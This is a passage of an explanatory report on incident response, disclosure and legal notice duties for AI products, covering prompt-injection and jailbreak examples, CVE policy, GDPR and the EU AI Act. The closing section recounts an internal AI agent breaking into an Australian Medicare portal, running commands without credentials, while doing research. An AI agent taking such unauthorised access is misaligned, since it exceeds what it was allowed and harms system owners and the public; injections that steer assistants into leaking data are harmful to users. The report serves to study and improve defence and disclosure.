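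Microsoft acknowledges that keeping few logs, deleting them early and removing names protect users but also make it harder to establish what a user saw or what data the model accessed. It advises companies to decide before an incident how to balance protecting users with being able to investigate.

The university might keep access records for a year, the text of ordinary conversations in its security logs for 30 days, and conversations that a classifier flagged for longer. It could hold the text in a separate store and log every staff member who opens it. But the jailbreaks that matter most are the ones the classifier missed, and the text of those conversations would be deleted after 30 days. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a scenario in which a company discovers that someone has been exploiting a prompt injection for three weeks. If the company kept text for only two weeks, it would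 have lost the text from the first week of the attack.

Investigators can limit the intrusion on users' privacy by searching conversations automatically for the technique used in the incident and reading only those that match. This also reduces how much harmful material staff have to read. Microsoft warns that reading violent or exploitative content for days affects people's health and judgement, and recommends rotating staff and scheduling breaks.

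### What the sample playbooks leave out

CoSAI's framework includes six sample playbooks, step-by-step plans that software can partly carry out. Five cover injection or poisoning, where instructions or corrupted data are planted in prompts, training sets, an agent's memory or the documents a model retrieves. None covers a missing ownership check, an open database or a leak between customers.

The sixth deals with stolen cloud credentials and is based on the Capital One breach. The team isolates the affected server, disables its keys, removes excessive permissions, and reads the storage logs to learn what the intruder copied. It then notifies regulators and customers. The same steps, with small changes, would work for most of the failures described in earlier sections.

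CoSAI deliberately focused on problems specific to AI because other frameworks already cover ordinary incidents. That division is reasonable, but it causes trouble when a prompt injection leaks data. In the prompt-injection playbook, the team quarantines the session, filters the document or disables the agent, then alerts security staff and records the event. The playbook has no step for identifying the people whose data leaked or for telling them. If an assistant forwarded Ana's email to a stranger, the team could complete every step without contacting her.

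CoSAI recommends holding a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident, to look for weaknesses in the system rather than someone to blame. After an access failure, reviewers might find that developers had tested every feature with only one account. After a jailbreak, it is less clear when the incident is resolved, because a watch period may last for weeks. It seems better to hold the review soon after the first classifier update, while people remember what happened, and add later results afterward.

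### When an incident belongs to two teams

Suppose text hidden in a shared file makes Ana's AI assistant send her conversations to a stranger. The security team handles the exposure by turning off the sending tool, revoking any credentials in the conversations and searching the logs for other victims. The safety team works out why the model obeyed the text and trains a classifier to catch similar attacks. If the model also produced dangerous content, the safety team judges how serious that was.

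One person should be in charge of the response to an incident, because otherwise each team may assume that another has taken the model offline. In CoSAI's sample division of roles, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers do the technical work, and the legal team advises. Microsoft recommends setting up communication channels between security, engineering, legal, communications and customer support before an incident, and testing them in exercises.

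Teams should contain the exposure first, because turning off a tool takes minutes and retraining may take weeks. Legal deadlines for notifying people may also be running. The exposure and the model's behavior can be fixed at different times, and neither team should treat the other's fix as proof that its own problem is solved.

This mistake is easy to make with the earlier report in which a story about a wizard got the model to look up Ben's tuition payments. If the safety team finishes its fix first, a security engineer who repeats the story will get a refusal and may close the report, even though the payment tool still does not check whose records it returns. The engineer should test the tool without the model, by logging in as Ana and sending it Ben's student number directly.

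## Publishing the flaw and notifying those affected

After the university has repaired its chatbot, it may still have to tell people what happened. Other organisations running the same software need to know which version is safe. Students may need to know who read their conversations, and a regulator may be entitled to a report. Different rules govern each notice, and a company can be required to send one but not the others.

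### From private report to advisory

Coordinated disclosure usually runs as follows:

1. The finder sends the company a private report with enough detail to repeat the fault.
2. The company confirms receipt. OpenAI (2025) aims to do this within three business days.
3. Engineers reproduce the fault, judge its severity and start a repair. The company may reserve a CVE number, but the record stays unpublished for now.
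4. The finder keeps quiet while the engineers work.
5. The two sides agree on a date and publish an advisory, which explains what the flaw allows, which versions have it and how to fix it.

A finder can pressure a slow company by setting a deadline. CERT/CC, a US coordination centre for software flaws, normally publishes 45 days after the first report, and Google's Project Zero team allows 90. Meta took 119 days, longer than either deadline, to fully fix the flaw that exposed users' prompts. OpenAI asks finders to stay silent until it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, but its CVE policy sets no date for finishing one, so a finder who followed that policy could wait indefinitely.

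The security company Tenable has had both quick and slow responses from OpenAI. According to the timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, Tenable reported a flaw on 15 April 2025 and wrote again six days later. OpenAI released the fix to 1% of users on 22 April and to everyone by 30 April. Releasing a fix gradually limits the damage if the fix breaks something, but in this case it left most users exposed for up to eight more days.

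In the other case, Tenable asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December 2024 and got an automatic reply pointing to Bugcrowd, the company that runs OpenAI's bounty. A week later OpenAI asked for details of the "support ticket", and Tenable had to explain that it was reporting a vulnerability. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* states that OpenAI had yet to deploy a solution. Publishing before a fix exists helps attackers, but it also gives users a reason to turn off the affected feature.

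### When the finder and the company disagree

In 2025 a security researcher and OpenAI disagreed about whether any chats had leaked. The researcher had been using an OpenAI model to transcribe audio files of nearly 1,500 seconds and had received fluent text unrelated to the audio, which looked like answers to other people's questions. One answer was a financial analysis of a little-known company in Kazakhstan. When the researcher asked ChatGPT for the same analysis without web search, it had no figures for the company, so it seemed unlikely that a model had invented the figures in the transcript.

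The researcher reported the flaw privately on 29 May and got an automatic reply. A second email on 10 June went unanswered. On 15 July, 47 days after the first report, the researcher published a warning without technical details. The researcher had avoided the bounty programme because its terms seemed to forbid publication even after the flaw was fixed.

OpenAI replied the next day that its software discarded the whole input when a recording produced too many tokens. The model then received an empty prompt, picked a random first token and continued from there. The researcher rechecked the financial analysis, found that most of its figures were suspiciously round and did not match public filings, and apologised for calling it a leak.

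OpenAI was almost certainly right about the cause, but the researcher had a fair complaint about the handling. A report that strangers' chats were leaking got no human answer for almost seven weeks, while a public post got one within a day. A member of OpenAI's security team acknowledged that the reply had taken a while and said that OpenAI is happy for researchers to publish after a fix if they ask.

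In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes a 2026 case in which he received what looked like a stranger's medical information while using ChatGPT normally. Reviewers closed his report as not reproducible and marked a follow-up as a duplicate. OpenAI later reopened the case because an internal review had found a technical issue that "occurred only in narrow conditions", then gave the report the highest priority and paid him $2,000.

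Uzonyi sometimes calls this a confirmed breach, but he also writes that OpenAI did not confirm that the information was authentic or belonged to another user. His account is good evidence that the reviewers closed a valid report too early, but it does not establish that a patient's records leaked.

An outsider cannot settle such a dispute, because leaked text and invented text can look identical. The company can search its stored conversations and files for the passage. If a long, distinctive passage turns up in another user's account, it almost certainly leaked. Finding no match is weaker evidence that the text was invented, since the company may have deleted the original. Uzonyi sensibly recommends checking real records before anyone closes a report of this kind, because repeating the prompt would probably not reproduce the text, whether it was a rare leak or an invention.

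### Which flaws get a CVE record

OpenAI is authorised to issue CVE numbers and published its policy on 20 November 2025. The policy covers flaws that outsiders report.

| Kind of flaw | Does OpenAI issue a CVE record? |
|---|---|
| Important, exploitable flaw in software that OpenAI distributes | Generally yes |
| Fault on OpenAI's own servers | Generally no |
| Misconfiguration | No |
| Jailbreak or hallucination | No; OpenAI takes these reports through other channels |

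A sensible reason to leave server faults out of CVE records is that people use the records largely to find out what they need to update, and customers have nothing to install when OpenAI repairs its own server. But someone who pasted a password into an exposed chat should still change it, and a company choosing between AI vendors would like to know how often each has leaked data.

As a result, CVE counts are a poor guide to where AI products fail. The flaws in Open WebUI, Chainlit and Langflow have CVE records because people install that software themselves. Under OpenAI's rules, the package store that let data cross between ChatGPT accounts would generally get no record, and neither would a misconfigured database like the one behind Chat & Ask AI, which held 300 million messages. The counts can therefore make open-source tools look like the main problem. Open-source code is also easier for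 outsiders to inspect, which probably adds to the imbalance.

The bug behind ChatGPT's 2023 leak has a record in the CVE catalogue, CVE-2023-28858, because it was in redis-py, a library that other developers install. If OpenAI had made the same mistake in its own server code, the leak would generally get no record under the company's present policy.

Other bodies issue numbers more readily. INCIBE issued them for both Millie flaws, including the restriction bypass, and Zhou and colleagues obtained records for faults in remote MCP servers. One company could therefore have many more records than another with identical faults. The public often depends on the finder to publish flaws in hosted products. For example, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) relied on Radware's researchers for its account of ShadowLeak.

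### Where jailbreaks are recorded

Jailbreaks have no comparable catalogue, so anyone studying them has to combine several kinds of document. These include system cards, in which developers describe their tests of new models, and incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. The EU wants its own incident reporting to align with the OECD's work, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*.

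| Record | What it usually contains | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CVE record | Affected versions and severity | The number of people affected |
| System card | Results of tests on one model | The prompts, and jailbreaks found later |
| Research paper | The technique and its success rate | The most dangerous prompts and answers |
| Incident database | What happened and who was harmed | The technique, and incidents that nobody made public |

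Developers often withhold the details of a jailbreak because a reworded version may still work. The confidentiality terms of jailbreak bounties also prevent other findings from being published.

A developer could keep the prompt secret and still publish the model version, the general subject, the success rate before and after the repair, and the dates. Outsiders could then see how long repairs take and whether old weaknesses return in new models.

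### When data-protection law requires notice

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires notice of some access failures. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The legal guide *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* gives this definition and the two tests that follow from it.

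If the university finds that changing 5012 to 5011 opens another student's chat, it has found a vulnerability. Because of the words "leads to", there is a personal data breach only if someone used the vulnerability to read that chat. Good logs can therefore show whether the university owes anyone a notice. Without them, it may have to assume that someone read the chat.

Article 33 of the GDPR, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to notify the regulator of a breach. It must do so promptly, if possible within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A late notice must explain the delay. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022* (2022), notice of a breach that crosses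 borders within the EU goes to a lead authority.

The test for telling individuals is stricter. The controller must inform them only if the breach is likely to put them at *high* risk. The university might apply the two tests like this:

| What happened | Tell the regulator? | Tell the students? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs show that nobody used the fault | No | No |
| The finder opened one chat about library hours and reported the fault | Probably not | No |
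| A student copied several classmates' chats about coursework | Probably | Perhaps not |
| A stranger copied thousands of chats, some about health or debts | Yes | Yes |
| A story got the model to explain how to make a dangerous chemical | No | No |

The cases in the middle rows require judgement, and the university makes that judgement first. It has an interest in finding the risk low, so it should write down its reasons in case the regulator disagrees.

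Under the GDPR, a company that handles data on a controller's behalf is a processor, and it must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. If the GDPR applied to the 302.ai exposure, 302.ai would probably have been a processor for the doll maker's support chatbot and would have had to tell the doll maker. The doll maker would then have decided whether to notify the regulator and its customers. Each company in the chain can add to the delay before the people whose chats leaked are told.

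The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline for telling the regulator from 72 to 96 hours and raising the threshold to focus on higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the Parliament come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the 72-hour rule still applies. The extra day would do little harm, but the higher threshold is more worrying because regulators would hear less about small leaks, which can be early signs of a badly built product.

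### Why a jailbreak alone usually triggers neither notice

The student who got instructions for a dangerous chemical did not obtain anyone's personal data, so there was no personal data breach and neither test applies, however harmful the answer was. The wizard story that got the model to look up Ben's tuition payments is different, because Ben's data reached someone with no right to it. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a jailbreak that makes a model repeat personal details from its training data is a breach of security.

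The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) can require providers to fix some jailbreaks, but it doesn't require them to announce those jailbreaks. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. For general image generators, the ban applies if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards include fixing reported ways around them. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

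### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

*Article 73* of the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened, whether or not anyone's data leaked. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, explains that these incidents include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and infringements of fundamental rights. Serious disruption of critical infrastructure also counts.

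| Incident | Latest time to report after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause, for example by experimenting with retraining a faulty model.

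Whether a system counts as "high-risk" depends on what it is for, not how much private data it holds. The list in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes systems that filter job applications, mark students' work or assess people's credit. A recruitment bot like McHire's Olivia might well qualify if it helped to evaluate applicants. The university's chatbot would not qualify if it only answered questions about tuition, but it might if it also graded essays. A general chat app would normally fall outside the list even if it stored hundreds of millions of conversations.

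It is also unclear when an access failure in a high-risk system would count as a serious incident. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a large leak of job applications could qualify. But Article 73 requires a causal link between the AI system and the incident, and an IDOR is a fault in the web server around the model. The link exists if "AI system" means the whole product, but it may not if the term covers only the part that evaluates applicants.

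Sources differ on when the duty begins. *Article 73* carries the original date of 2 August 2026. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which has the amended timetable, does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, but it does list the rules that define high-risk systems, so for now Article 73 has nothing to apply to. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the practical dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

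Even then, many existing systems will be exempt. If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the amended Act covers it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. A provider that built both the system and its underlying model will generally report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, which could include severe harm from a jailbreak.

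Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers of software sold in the EU must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. This requirement has applied since 11 September 2026, according to Better Regulation's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024).

### When an AI agent is the intruder

All these laws are written for cases where the AI product, or the data in it, needs protecting. In June 2026 the unauthorised party was itself an AI agent. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using documents tabled in Australia's parliament.

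The agent first tried to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics institute but failed. It then found a way to run commands, without an account or password, on the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

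| Date in 2026 (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
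| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | News outlets report the government's announcement |

Some reports date the break-in to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. The account of the event on 22 September comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. According to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), the announcement confirmed that the agent had accessed public and non-public files.

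The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. That explains the four weeks between OpenAI recording the incident and emailing the agency, but a two-line warning in August would have let the agency fix the flaw and save its logs. The agency was also slow, taking 12 days after the email arrived to ask OpenAI for details.

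Australian law governs this case, but the European rules show how hard it is to say who had to give notice. Under the GDPR, the agency would be the controller, but it could not report a break-in it did not know about. OpenAI was not the agency's processor, so it would not have had a processor's duty to warn the agency. If the agent reached no personal data, there was no personal data breach, but the public evidence that it reached none comes mainly from OpenAI. Article 73 of the EU AI Act would not require a report either, because it covers high-risk systems on the market, and this was an internal agent doing research.

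OpenAI handled the matter much as an outside researcher would, by emailing an address meant for public tips about a "security vulnerability". The agency checked this inbox once a day. The address was an odd fit for news of a break-in. The owner of a system needs to fix a reported vulnerability, but after a break-in it should also preserve its logs and look for other damage, and the news should go to staff who answer at any hour.

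It is harder to decide who should warn those affected when a customer runs the agent. Suppose a university asks a commercial agent to compare tuition fees, and the agent breaks into another university's server. The first university set the task, but the AI company may be the only one with a full record of what the agent did. Each could reasonably expect the other to send the warning.

Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The legislation could require whoever discovers such a break-in to warn the system's owner within a few days, even if the investigation is unfinished. It would also need to require companies to monitor their agents, because a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't make them discover break-ins sooner. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find this break-in, and found it only through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs.
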